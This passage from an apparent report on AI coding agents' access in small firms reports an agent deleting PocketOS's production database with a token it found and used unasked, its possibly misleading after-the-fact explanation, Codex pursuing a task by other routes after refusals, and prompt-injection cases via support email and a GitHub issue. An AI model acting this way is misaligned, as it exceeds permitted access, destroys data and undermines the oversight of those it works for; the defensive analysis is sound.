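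The OECD found that 57.3% of firms in information and communications technology used AI, the highest share of any industry. In *The automation shift*, Okuneva reports a survey of more than 1,100 developers in which 64% had started using agents and 25% used them regularly. Sonar, the company behind the survey, sells tools for checking code and has an interest in showing that agents are spreading fast. The typical small business still probably had no agent with broad access when these surveys took place. The problem mostly concerns small software teams and other firms where somebody has started building their own tools.

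### Who handles security in a small firm

The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026) has the most detailed official figures on security by firm size. It covers a random sample of 2,112 businesses, surveyed between August and December 2025, and leaves out sole traders. The table shows the share of businesses with each arrangement.

| | 1–9 employees | 10–49 | 50–249 | 250 or more |
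|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal policy on security risks | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Security training in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Board member responsible for security | 29% | 37% | 52% | 68% |
| Review of risks from direct suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| External security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |

DSIT also recorded the job title of the person each business named as most responsible for security. In firms with fewer than ten employees, this was usually the owner, chief executive or another senior manager, and only 3% named someone in an IT role. Firms with 10 to 49 employees most often named a general office manager (26%). Job titles are a rough guide, since they show who answered the survey, but they suggest that security in a small firm is normally done alongside another job.

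In a small organization, one person is often the developer, the administrator and the approver. In a larger company, a developer who wants an agent to reach the customer database may have to ask a database administrator, who loses nothing by refusing. In a firm of five, the developer probably has the administrator's password already, and the agent's requests for approval go to the person who most wants the task finished.

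Having no security staff also means that nobody is paid to narrow an agent's access. An outside provider could do it, and 64% of firms with 10 to 49 employees have one. In an interview for the DSIT survey, the chief executive of a small business said the IT provider had "the final say in control". But a provider that looks after laptops and email accounts may never hear that a developer has connected an agent to the company's servers.

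A firm without its own policy in effect adopts the vendor's. In the DSIT survey, 38% of businesses said security wasn't a major concern when they bought software because they bought from established companies. Only 22% considered it to a large extent, compared with 69% of large businesses. Among businesses that used AI or were adopting or considering it, 24% had security practices for managing its risks, and 31% had no plans for them.

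The OECD's *Generative AI and the SME workforce* similarly found that a third or fewer of SMEs using generative AI were training staff or setting internal guidelines. In WeLiveSecurity's *The SMB cybersecurity squeeze*, the security company ESET reports that 40% of 4,400 small and mid-sized businesses had no AI policy, and that policies were more common in firms that had already had an incident. ESET sells protection to such firms, so its figure deserves more caution than DSIT's. Incidents may lead firms to write policies, but firms with policies may also be better at noticing incidents.

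Relying on the vendor can be a reasonable choice. Vendors employ security specialists, so a strict default may be better than anything a five-person firm without specialists would have set up itself. If a vendor ships its agent with a sandbox switched on, thousands of small firms get the protection without having to set it up. But a firm that relies on the vendor also inherits any loose defaults, and defaults vary by product and subscription plan.

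### What narrow access costs a five-person firm

Small organizations usually leave access broad because they lack time, so it is useful to estimate how much time an agent saves them. In the firm from the earlier example, five people each run four agent sessions a day, which comes to 400 sessions in a month of 20 working days. If each session saves ten minutes, the agent saves the firm about 67 hours in its first month.

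Suppose one developer sets up narrow access before anyone starts. The hours below are invented but allow for someone who has never done this.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| List the systems and data the agent can reach | 2 |
| Create a limited database account for the agent | 3 |
| Set up a sandbox and repair what it breaks | 5 |
| Write and test the permission rules | 2 |
| Move backups out of the agent's reach and test one | 4 |
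| **Total** | **16** |

The limits will sometimes block legitimate work, so this estimate includes four hours a month for fixing them. With 16 hours of setup, narrow access takes 20 hours in the first month. The agent still saves the firm 47 hours that month, compared with 67 without the limits. It saves about three hours and 20 minutes a day, so the firm recovers the setup time within a week.

On these numbers, the firm as a whole saves more time than the setup takes, but the work falls on one developer. Each person saves about 13 hours over the month, while the developer who sets up the limits spends 20 and finishes the month about seven hours behind. The other four keep all the time they save and may also complain when the sandbox blocks something. A developer who is free to choose will therefore probably put the setup off. A founder can fix this by assigning the setup and moving a deadline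 to make room for it.

The result depends on how much time the agent saves. At two minutes per session, it would save only 13 hours in the first month, which is less time than the limits require. The agent could also do some of the setup, such as drafting the permission rules. In the OECD survey, 21% of SMEs already used generative AI to make up for missing digital skills. The agent's help might cut the 16 hours considerably, but somebody would still have to understand the rules well enough to check them.

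The benefit of narrow access is much harder to see than its cost. Over a year, setup and upkeep take 64 hours, or $3,840 at $60 an hour. If a serious accident would cost the firm $100,000, the limits pay for themselves if they prevent one every 26 years. At 4,800 sessions a year, that is one accident in 125,000 sessions. By the rule of thumb used for the 300 clean sessions, the firm would need 375,000 clean sessions, or 78 years, to show that its accident rate was lower than that.

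A small firm therefore can't learn from its own record whether the limits are worth the money. Most years would pass without a serious accident with or without them, so the developer who spent 64 hours on the limits couldn't show that they had prevented one.

Owners' ordinary experience with security may lead them to think precautions are a waste. DSIT asked businesses that had suffered a breach or attack what the most disruptive one had cost them, and the median answer was £0. Among micro and small businesses, the cost at the 95th percentile was £4,000. Most of these incidents were phishing emails, so they are little guide to what an agent could do to a database. But owners probably have them in mind when deciding how much time to give security.

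For some firms, broad access is a reasonable choice. If the worst accident would cost $5,000, the full set of limits would have to prevent about three accidents every four years to pay for itself. A firm whose agent can only reach replaceable files might do better to spend four hours on a tested backup and skip the rest. For a firm with a valuable database, the best use of time is probably the three hours it takes to set up a limited account. If the agent can't reach an administrator's login, that account may reduce a possible $100,000 loss to a much smaller one.

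### Whether size is the cause

This section has so far relied on the assumption that small firms give agents too much access partly because they are small. The best argument for this is that much of the setup work is the same whatever the firm's size. The 16 hours come to more than three hours per person in a firm of five. A company of 500 has more systems and might need ten times as long, but that is only about 20 minutes per person. It can also pay one specialist to write a single set of rules for every team.

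Small firms may also find agents more useful, which would make them less patient with anything that slows an agent down. In Sonar's survey, developers at small and mid-sized businesses reported a 67% effectiveness rate for "vibe coding", or building software by describing it in ordinary language, compared with 52% at large companies. Sonar presents this as a sign that agents help smaller teams more, but the figures cover only one kind of task and reflect developers' own opinions. The gap may instead arise because small firms have more new projects and less old code to work around. The survey didn't cover what the agents had permission to do.

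Small firms have some advantages in controlling an agent's access. They have only a few systems, so an afternoon is enough to list everything an agent can reach. The person who notices a problem can usually revoke the access within minutes, without opening a ticket or finding out which department owns the account. Everyone may also know what the agent is for, which makes an unnecessary permission easier to spot.

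Many firms don't seem to use the first of these advantages. Only 29% of all businesses in the DSIT survey had a list of their critical assets, compared with 70% of large ones, even though a small firm's list would be much shorter. But small firms generally take some care over access. Across all businesses, 73% restricted administrator rights to specific users. Among firms with fewer than ten employees, the share requiring two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) rose from 35% to 43% in a year.

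Having few resources can also make people cautious. One small business told the DSIT interviewers that it would want something like an accountant's qualification for AI before it would "let it go anywhere near our spreadsheets". Another had only a restricted chatbot on its website and was in no hurry to add more. Firms like these may grant less unnecessary access than a large company with an ambitious AI program, because they have no agents.

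Large firms often skip security work they could afford. In the DSIT survey, 28% of large businesses had not carried out a risk assessment covering security in the past year, and about half had not reviewed the risks from their direct suppliers. Employing someone to raise security concerns doesn't always help either. At one medium-sized business, an employee pointed out that a new customer-records system did not support multi-factor authentication, but the company adopted the system anyway.

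Breach figures can't settle whether small firms are safer than large ones. In the DSIT survey, 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42% of those with fewer than ten employees. Large businesses were also more likely to report that staff had accessed files or networks without authorization, at 6% against 1% of businesses overall. But DSIT notes that smaller organizations may be worse at detecting and reporting breaches, and large ones have more employees who can make a mistake.

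Firms of different sizes also differ in other ways, such as what their staff know. A five-person security consultancy probably controls its agents better than a retailer with 500 employees, because its staff know how to do so. In Thong's 1999 survey, business size and employees' knowledge were separate influences on adoption, and they may well have separate effects on how much access agents get. A five-person team inside a large company can also work much like a small firm if it chooses its own tools and runs agents from its developers' laptops. Surveys that sort answers by the size of the whole company would not show this.

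No published study appears to compare agents' permissions in small and large firms. The surveys support the claim that small firms have fewer security staff, policies and training, but it is an inference that this leads them to give agents too much access. A study could test this by comparing teams that use the same agent for similar work in firms of different sizes. It would record what the agent could access on the first day and three months later, and control for how much each team knew about security. If small and large firms no longer differed after controlling for that knowledge, a small firm would gain more from a few hours of outside advice than from hiring someone to supervise its agents.

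## Giving an agent credentials and connecting it to services

A small team often decides what an agent can access when someone first connects it to an outside service. The service requires a credential, and the quickest one for the developer to supply is one that already exists. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists the credentials that agents typically inherit from a developer's machine: a key for logging in to servers, a personal token for the code-hosting site, a saved cloud login, and a token for publishing software packages. These are all bearer secrets, meaning anyone with a copy can use them from any machine for anything they permit.

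### Four choices at setup

The developer first has to decide whether the agent will use a person's account or its own. If it uses a person's account, the service can't distinguish the agent's actions from that person's, and the firm may not be able to revoke access for one without the other. A separate account avoids both problems and can start with no access. But it takes longer to create, some services charge for an extra user, and somebody has to work out what access the agent needs.

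An agent may need write access for some tasks and only read access for others. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives an example from GitHub. An agent that connects with an older "classic" token covering repositories gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and can use them in every repository the token's owner can open. It needs two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository. GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens that allow only reading in a single repository. But the next task may be to repair a failing build, which requires writing, so a developer who expects that task has a reason to grant write access in advance.

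Many firms keep a staging environment, a copy of their product where they test changes before customers see them. An agent working there needs only staging credentials. But if the live credentials are in another file on the same laptop, the agent can probably read those too, so having a separate staging environment does little to keep it out of the live system.

Finally, a token can expire after an hour or a month, or last until somebody deletes it. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which supply agents with tools. Of these, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens with a limited scope and lifetime. Fixed keys are a problem mainly because they leak. Ganesan also cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, of which 2,117 were valid.

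Broad access is usually faster to set up, and sometimes a connection offers nothing narrower. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an MCP server doesn't check each tool separately once an agent has logged in. The team then has to block unneeded tools in the agent's own settings.

Ordinary cloud software can also have far more permissions than it needs. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) examined 789 open-source applications built for AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs small pieces of code on demand. It compared the permissions in each application's settings with the calls its code made. The average application had about 419 permissions and needed fewer than two.

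Applications varied widely around that average, and the analysis found no excess in 52% of them. Much of the excess came from wildcards, short entries that grant many permissions at once. For example, `s3:*` allows all 106 actions on Amazon's storage service. Yeboah-Duako and Datta explain that developers use wildcards to deploy faster. Typing one takes a few seconds, while finding the right action among 106 means reading documentation. Shared policies also added to the excess. Policies that covered a whole application granted about 96 times the permissions needed, compared with 3.6 times for policies written for a single function. A firm that gives all its agents the same token is likely to have a similar problem.

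### Why access errors push one way

Suppose a developer sets up an agent to send a weekly summary of orders but gives it a database account that can't read the orders table. The first run fails with an error, and the developer quickly corrects the account's permissions. If the developer had used an administrator's account instead, the summary would have arrived on time, with no sign that the agent could also delete every order.

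An agent with too little access stops working at once, but nothing signals when it has too much. Xiang, Wu and colleagues describe the same problem among human system administrators in *Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics* (2019). Excess access doesn't cause crashes or slow anything down, so it can go unnoticed until an attacker exploits it. Shen, Shan and Zhou observe in *Multiview* that users tell an administrator when they are locked out but rarely notice or complain when they can open too much.

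The main evidence that this affects what people do is older than AI agents. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (Xu et al., 2017) examined how administrators responded when a legitimate user couldn't get in. According to *From Paranoia to Compliance* (Busch, Klostermeyer et al.), the study used 486 real cases from online forums and mailing lists. In 38.1% of cases, the administrator solved the problem by granting too much access.

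Xu and colleagues traced many of these mistakes to trial and error. An administrator would change a setting, see whether the user could get in, and change something else if not. This procedure can detect only when a user has too little access. Once the user gets in, the administrator stops, even if the last change opened the files to everyone.

The researchers thought the underlying problem was that the software gave administrators too little information about why it had refused access. In the same study, 87.0% of administrators checked the logs but only 1.6% looked at the source code, according to slides by Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023) on their follow-up work. If the log contained only "permission denied", most had little other help except advice from strangers. In one forum thread about the Apache web server, the most popular answer was to switch off the server's access control completely.

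Two experiments suggest that people make far fewer insecure fixes to access problems when they have better information. In *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, Shen and colleagues gave 32 administrators real access problems to fix and varied only the log message. Those who saw the original messages made 27 insecure fixes, while those who saw more detailed messages made one. The *Multiview* experiment gave 20 professionals and graduate students a report on the possible fixes and their side effects, and insecure fixes fell from 44% to 2%. Both teams tested their own tools on small groups, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The results also suggest that most of the administrators weren't careless, since they chose the narrow fix once they could see what it was.

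38.1% is probably too high for everyday work, because people tend to post on forums about problems they found hard to solve. It also describes single repairs by people, with no agents involved and no record of how access changed over months. Still, a much lower rate would add up. Suppose a firm makes 20 grants to its agents in a year, and half are too narrow at first and have to be repaired. If 38% of the repairs go too far, the firm ends the year with about four excessive permissions, even though none of the original grants was too broad. At 10%, it would have one. The extra permissions stay because they don't cause failures that would make anyone look at them.

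Some cloud providers offer tools that flag excess permissions. Yeboah-Duako and Datta point out that these tools check software that is already running, so the software has the excess permissions for a while before anyone finds out.

An agent can make the problem worse because it reads the error message itself and may immediately try another route, perhaps with another credential, before anyone knows that something failed. An ordinary program stops when a service refuses it, and a person decides what to do next.

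### The PocketOS deletion

That seems to be what happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental businesses. On Friday, April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database on Railway, a cloud hosting service. The founder, Crane, described the events that weekend in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

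By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. Deleting the volume required a Railway token, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web domains. Nobody at PocketOS knew that it also worked for every other operation in Railway's API, the interface programs use to send commands to the service.

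The agent used the token to send one command, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. It took nine seconds. The volume held the live customer data, and deleting it also deleted Railway's backups of it. The most recent backup PocketOS could restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether the data was recoverable. On April 27, he posted that Railway had recovered it, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

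Crane wrote his post before the recovery, when he was angry with both vendors and had already contacted lawyers. Railway gave its version in a company blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), which also promotes Railway's products for agents. The table compares the two accounts.

| | Crane's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent was doing | A routine staging task, until it met a credential mismatch | Trying to fix something unrelated to the database |
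| Where it found the token | In a file unrelated to the task | On the user's machine |
| What the token covered | Every operation in the API | The whole account, the broadest scope available |
| Whether narrower tokens existed | No | Yes, but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious |
| Safeguards on deletion | None | None in the API, but a 48-hour delay in the dashboard |
| Backups | Deleted with the volume | Appeared to be unavailable, but offsite copies survived |
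| Outcome | No answer after 30 hours | All data recovered |

Railway therefore confirmed the most important facts: the agent found a token with far too much access, and one command was enough to delete a production volume. The nine seconds, the staging task and the token's original purpose come only from Crane.

The two accounts conflict on whether PocketOS could have created a narrower token. Abdelwahab says tokens can be limited to one workspace or one project, and a project token to a single environment, such as staging. So Crane was wrong that tokens couldn't be limited at all. But these limits restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. The only permissions Abdelwahab mentions for particular kinds of action are in OAuth, which Railway designed for outside apps that act for a user, so Crane may well be right that he had no simple way to create a token only for domains.

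The agent's reason for deleting the volume is the least certain part of the incident. When Crane asked it afterwards, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. He calls this reply a confession, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, in *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, cautions that an AI system's own reports can be incomplete or misleading. A model that has to explain an earlier action will generate something plausible, which isn't a record of what caused the action. Railway confirmed the command and the token's scope, so the argument that the token gave too much access doesn't depend on the agent's reply.

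This case shows initial excess more clearly than drift, because the token covered the whole account from the day Crane created it. It also shows one-sided feedback. The token managed domains as intended, so nobody had a reason to find out what else it could do. Time may have contributed, because a token that Crane needed for one job was still on the machine when an agent went looking for one. But even a company that checked every change in its agent's access would probably have missed the problem.

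### A support assistant that gains access in four steps

In a hypothetical example of drift, a five-person firm that sells invoicing software connects an AI assistant to its support mailbox in January and has it post a daily summary for the staff. The assistant does this well, and over the next six months the firm gives it three more permissions.

| Grant | Why the firm agrees | What a stranger's email can now change with no person in between |
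|---|---|---|
| January: read the mailbox | Sorting email takes an hour a day | The summary |
| March: edit support tickets | Staff copy the summaries into tickets by hand | The content and priority of tickets |
| May: change code | Many tickets report small bugs | Proposed code, which a developer reads before deploying it |
| July: deploy code that passes the tests | Small fixes wait days for the developer | The live system |

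Anyone can write to a support address. Suppose a stranger reports that the invoice export is broken and says the fix is to remove the login check from the export page. The assistant opens a ticket and changes the code. The automated tests pass because none of them covers the login check, and the assistant deploys the change. Anyone who has the page's URL can now download customers' invoices.

The stranger could be an attacker or just a customer with a bad idea. A good model might well recognize the problem and refuse. But if it doesn't, the firm has no developer in August to catch the change, as it would have had in June.

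The July grant is the first that lets a stranger's email influence the live system without a person's involvement. (The May grant would have done so if merged code went live automatically and the assistant could merge its own changes.) The danger comes from combining deployment with the earlier grants. The July request looks reasonable by itself, since many firms let a program deploy code that has passed its tests, and this is fairly safe when trusted people wrote the code. If the firm had made the same four grants in the opposite order, the path would have been completed by permission to read the mailbox, which looks like the most harmless request of the four.

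The firm therefore needs to compare each request with everything the assistant already has. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* uses a test for this called the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should not have all three of untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The support mailbox contains both strangers' messages and customers' private details, so the assistant had the first two in January. Permission to edit tickets added the third in March, which broke the rule. The rule may be too strict for tickets, where most mistakes take a minute to correct, but applying it would have made the firm consider the combination two grants before it became dangerous.

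Revoking a permission mid-session doesn't fully undo it. Once the agent has read an email, the text stays in its working memory even if the firm disconnects the mailbox. The paper therefore counts everything an agent has had access to since the session began.

Using one assistant to read email and write tickets and another to read tickets and change code helps less than it seems to, because a stranger's words can reach the second assistant inside a ticket. Somebody still has to read either the ticket before the coding starts or the code before it goes live. At three minutes each, reviewing ten fixes a week would take half an hour.

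An agent's access can also grow without the organization asking for it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes how new features in an MCP server come with requests for additional scopes, while nobody reduces the permissions when old features are removed. The ticket system that the firm connected in March might give the assistant more access by July than anyone there had considered.

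A single broad token can create the same kind of combination on the first day, without a series of small grants. In a 2025 attack that Ganesan describes, someone posted a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository. An agent read the issue, then read its user's private repositories and published their contents. One token gave the agent access to all of these repositories. A fine-grained token that could only read the public repository would have prevented the attack.

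### Limiting what credentials and connections can do

Four measures apply at this stage: tokens that have narrow permissions and expire, separate storage for live credentials, backups the agent can't reach, and delayed deletion. The setup times below are rough estimates for someone doing the work for the first time.

Creating a narrow token takes about half an hour the first time, mostly to find out which permissions the task needs, and perhaps ten minutes after that. If tokens expire, they also have to be renewed. Renewing six tokens every three months, at ten minutes each, would take a firm four hours a year. The agent stops if someone forgets a renewal, which makes "never expires" tempting the next time, so it helps if the service handles renewal. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's own MCP server issues short-lived tokens, lets the user pick which projects they cover, and leaves no token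 on the disk.

It's less clear that a narrower token would have protected PocketOS's live database. A token limited to staging couldn't have deleted it, but couldn't have managed the live service's domains either. A token limited to the live project might still have been able to delete the volume. A token for domain changes alone would have prevented the deletion, if PocketOS had been able to create one. Least privilege is sound advice here, but a customer can't make a token narrower than the service allows. An expiry date would have helped only if it had passed before April 24, and Crane does not say how old the token was.

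Keeping live credentials away from the agent is more promising because it doesn't depend on what scopes the service offers. The firm could move them to a password manager that asks for a person's approval, or to a separate computer or user account that agents never use. This might take half a day, since somebody has to search the developers' machines for old copies. After that, it might take a minute or two whenever a person needs live access. If PocketOS had done this, the agent would have found no token that worked on the live system. The search for old copies would have mattered most, because the token was in a file that nobody associated with the task.

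Attackers can steal credentials stored on a developer's machine, so an agent's mistakes are not the only risk. In a 2025 attack through Nx, a widely used set of programming tools, malicious packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Ganesan reports that the packages even used AI tools already installed on those machines to search for secrets. Anyone who gets a copy of a credential can use it, even if the original is kept in a secure store. Ganesan proposes keys that never leave secure hardware and limits that a person has signed, but has not yet built a full version.

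A backup that the agent couldn't reach would have made the deletion much less damaging, though it wouldn't have prevented it. The backup should be with another provider, or at least in another account, and its credential should not be on any machine where an agent runs. In the earlier estimate for a five-person firm, moving the backups and testing one took four hours. With a nightly copy, PocketOS would have lost at most about a day of bookings instead of three months' worth, and it could have started restoring its data on Friday evening. Railway had offsite copies that the agent couldn't reach, and PocketOS got its data back because of them. But Crane didn't know whether they could be used, so they were no help to his customers that weekend.

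Testing a backup matters as much as making one. Crane thought he had recent backups, but Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. Trying to restore a backup without the original volume would have exposed the problem before any data was lost.

Delayed deletion takes the least work where a provider offers it. The service marks data as deleted but keeps it for a set time so that the customer can undo the command. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours when a person deleted them in the dashboard, but its API, which agents and scripts use, deleted them immediately until Railway changed it after the incident. With the same delay on the API, PocketOS could have recovered its database within minutes, since Crane noticed the loss almost at once. A firm can check for this gap in 15 minutes by creating an empty test volume, deleting it through the API and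 trying to restore it.

The delay works only if somebody notices in time. The agent deleted the database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. A company closed for the weekend could have missed it.

Delayed deletion also covers only the commands that the provider recognizes as deletions. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's forum, a children's science education business asked for the same kind of recovery that PocketOS had received. It had run a command inside its database that erased the tables but left the volume in place. Someone replied that these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguard applied to the deletion of a volume. An agent with an administrator's database account can run that command too. The firm would need its own backup to recover, or a limited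 database account to block the command.

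## Answering an agent's requests for approval

Narrow credentials limit the damage an agent can do, but most useful agents still have some access that could cause harm. Many products handle this with approval requests. These requests protect a firm only if the person answering can tell a dangerous action from a routine one and is still paying attention when a dangerous one appears.

Approving a single action doesn't by itself widen an agent's access. But a developer who has stopped reading the requests has little reason to keep answering them, and can usually stop them with a saved rule or a bypass mode. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often leave users to choose between frequent requests and an automated reviewer that they can barely inspect or control.

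### What the person has to work out

An approval request normally shows the command an agent wants to run, and the person has to work out what it will do. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in one file. Codex requested approval for a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched the file for the result. Only the replacement changed anything, and the user had to find it in a dense line of shell code. The request also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. A user who chose that option with only this replacement in mind could have let the agent edit many other files without asking.

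Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the command runs whatever code is in that file, and the request doesn't show the code. Zhong and colleagues found that in 31 of their 290 reports of file misuse, the approval request gave the user too little information about what would happen.

Before approving a change to a database, a developer needs to know whether the database is the live one, whether the task requires the change and whether the firm could undo it. The command itself doesn't include this information. A request to approve the deletion at PocketOS would probably have shown a volume's identifier, but not that the volume held customers' bookings.

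Refusing a request can also be less effective than it looks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports one developer's account of refusing several requests from Codex. After a while Codex stopped asking but carried on with the task, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. A refusal blocks one action, but the person may have meant to rule out every way of getting the same result. For example, someone who won't let an agent open a password file probably doesn't want it to find the password elsewhere either.

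### Why attention fades

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many similar approval requests. Researchers had studied the same problem with security warnings for years before coding agents existed. They call the underlying process habituation, a weaker response to something a person has seen many times. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains that the brain forms a model of a warning and unconsciously compares later warnings with it. If a new warning looks similar, the person relies on the model and looks less closely.

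Vance and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In one, they tracked participants' eye movements and brain activity while showing them warnings over a five-day workweek. Attention fell during the week, recovering only partly overnight. In the other, people installed apps on their mobile devices for three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded the warnings much less by the end. When the researchers kept changing a warning's appearance, for example with a new color or a short animation, people continued to heed it for longer.

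Vance and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) had people answer the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

Harmless messages can make people pay less attention to serious ones. *The Fog of Warnings* describes three experiments, two of them in the field, in which people who had grown used to ordinary notifications also became less responsive to security warnings. This can happen even when people know the difference. Approving a coding agent's requests poses a particular problem because a request to delete a database can look almost the same as a request to list a folder.

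Older research found that people heed some kinds of warnings much more than others. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million real browser warnings. Users clicked through only 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious software and phishing sites, but they clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings that it couldn't verify a site's identity.

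The gap probably exists partly because warnings about malicious sites were nearly always right, while identity warnings often came from a harmless mistake by the site's owner. This can't be the whole explanation, because Firefox users clicked through only 33% of its identity warnings. Firefox saved a user's exceptions, whereas Chrome showed the warning again each time. An agent's approval requests are closer to Chrome's identity warnings, because they appear repeatedly and almost all are for ordinary work.

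### What developers say they do

In the largest survey on this question, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. The table shows the share who did so often or very often for at least one type.

| Group | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 130 of 203 | 64% |
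| Carefully review most or all generated code | 64 of 105 | 61% |
| Review code less carefully | 65 of 97 | 67% |
| Aware of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice | 103 of 147 | 70% |
| Not aware of one | 20 of 46 | 43% |

The 64% figure includes every developer who often carelessly approved at least one type of action. The shares for individual types were much lower, ranging from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

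Careful code reviewers were about as likely as everyone else to approve actions without close review. The six-point difference could easily be due to chance, although the sample is too small to rule out a moderate real difference. Wu and colleagues suggest that the two jobs differ because a code reviewer looks at a finished change and can return to it later, while someone approving an action has to predict its effect in the middle of other work. A command can also do harm that never appears in the code, such as deleting data or exposing a password. A small firm therefore can't assume that its most careful code reviewer will also be the most careful at approving an agent's actions.

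Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't compensate with closer review or more safeguards. Wu and colleagues compared the autonomy that developers allowed in 11 kinds of work with how they handled the seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who allowed more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. The study found no link between autonomy and ten kinds of safeguard in any of 110 combinations. The most common safeguard, used by 63% of respondents, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions. Many firms therefore probably rely most heavily on approval where people read the requests least.

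Wu and colleagues discarded most of the 583 responses they received. They removed 122 for problems such as duplication and failed attention checks, 251 because people finished too quickly, and seven after reading them individually. One of the seven included an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". This screening probably removed some honest answers and missed some false ones. But the main results were in the same direction for people recruited through social media and people from a paid research panel, which makes it less likely that the screening produced those results.

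The survey has other limits that screening can't fix. Developers described their own habits, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. The developers answered only once, so the results can't show whether greater autonomy leads to careless approval, the reverse, or neither. Wu and colleagues also didn't ask about saved rules that approve some commands in advance. A developer with many such rules might see only the unusual requests and read them all, while one with no rules might sensibly approve dozens of harmless requests at a glance.

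Salerno and colleagues asked more directly whether people read requests. They interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (respondents could give more than one answer). A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee was quite concerned about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

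The percentages depend on how the question is worded. When Salerno and colleagues asked about attention to permissions in general, 70.1% said they paid close attention, far more than the 47.7% who said they read requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues did not ask survey respondents how large their companies were, and only one of the 18 interviewees worked at a firm with 50 people or fewer. Wu and colleagues' sample may be closer to small organizations, since 32.5% of respondents answered as freelance or independent developers.

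### Limits people say they would never cross

Practitioners who skim most requests may still have firm limits. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same of email and other personal information. For root or `sudo` access, which gives a program control of the whole computer, the figure was 56.1%. Only 23.4% said they would never allow deletion, although 69.2% were less willing to allow it than other actions.

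These answers are compatible with quick approval if people slow down for dangerous requests, and 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. That would be a sensible way to use limited attention, but only if people can recognize the dangerous requests at a glance.

A request to use `sudo` is easier to recognize than one that exposes sensitive data, because the word appears in the command. Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more comfortable with read-only access, but that is enough for an agent to obtain a password or a customer's details. For example, a request to open a settings file is read-only, but the file may contain an administrator's token. Someone could quickly approve the request because it seems safe, without noticing that it crosses a limit they had called absolute.

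Some experimental evidence suggests that people approve more than their stated limits allow. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, another decided only on requests that an automated check forwarded to them, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

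Two of the unrequested actions involved private information, which the task didn't require. A "never" rule would have blocked both without hindering the task. But only 10 of the 35 people who set rules chose "never" for private information, while 23 chose "ask". When the assistant later asked to read private messages, 17 of those 23 approved the request.

The participants weren't developers and the messages weren't their own, so this doesn't prove that Salerno and colleagues' respondents would do the same. But it suggests that enforcing a limit through settings is safer than relying on people to uphold it. If a firm never wants its agent to use root access, it can run the agent from an account without administrator rights, so nobody has to recognize the request while busy.

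### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct measurement of how well people catch dangerous requests. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated approval check that replaces the person in auto mode.

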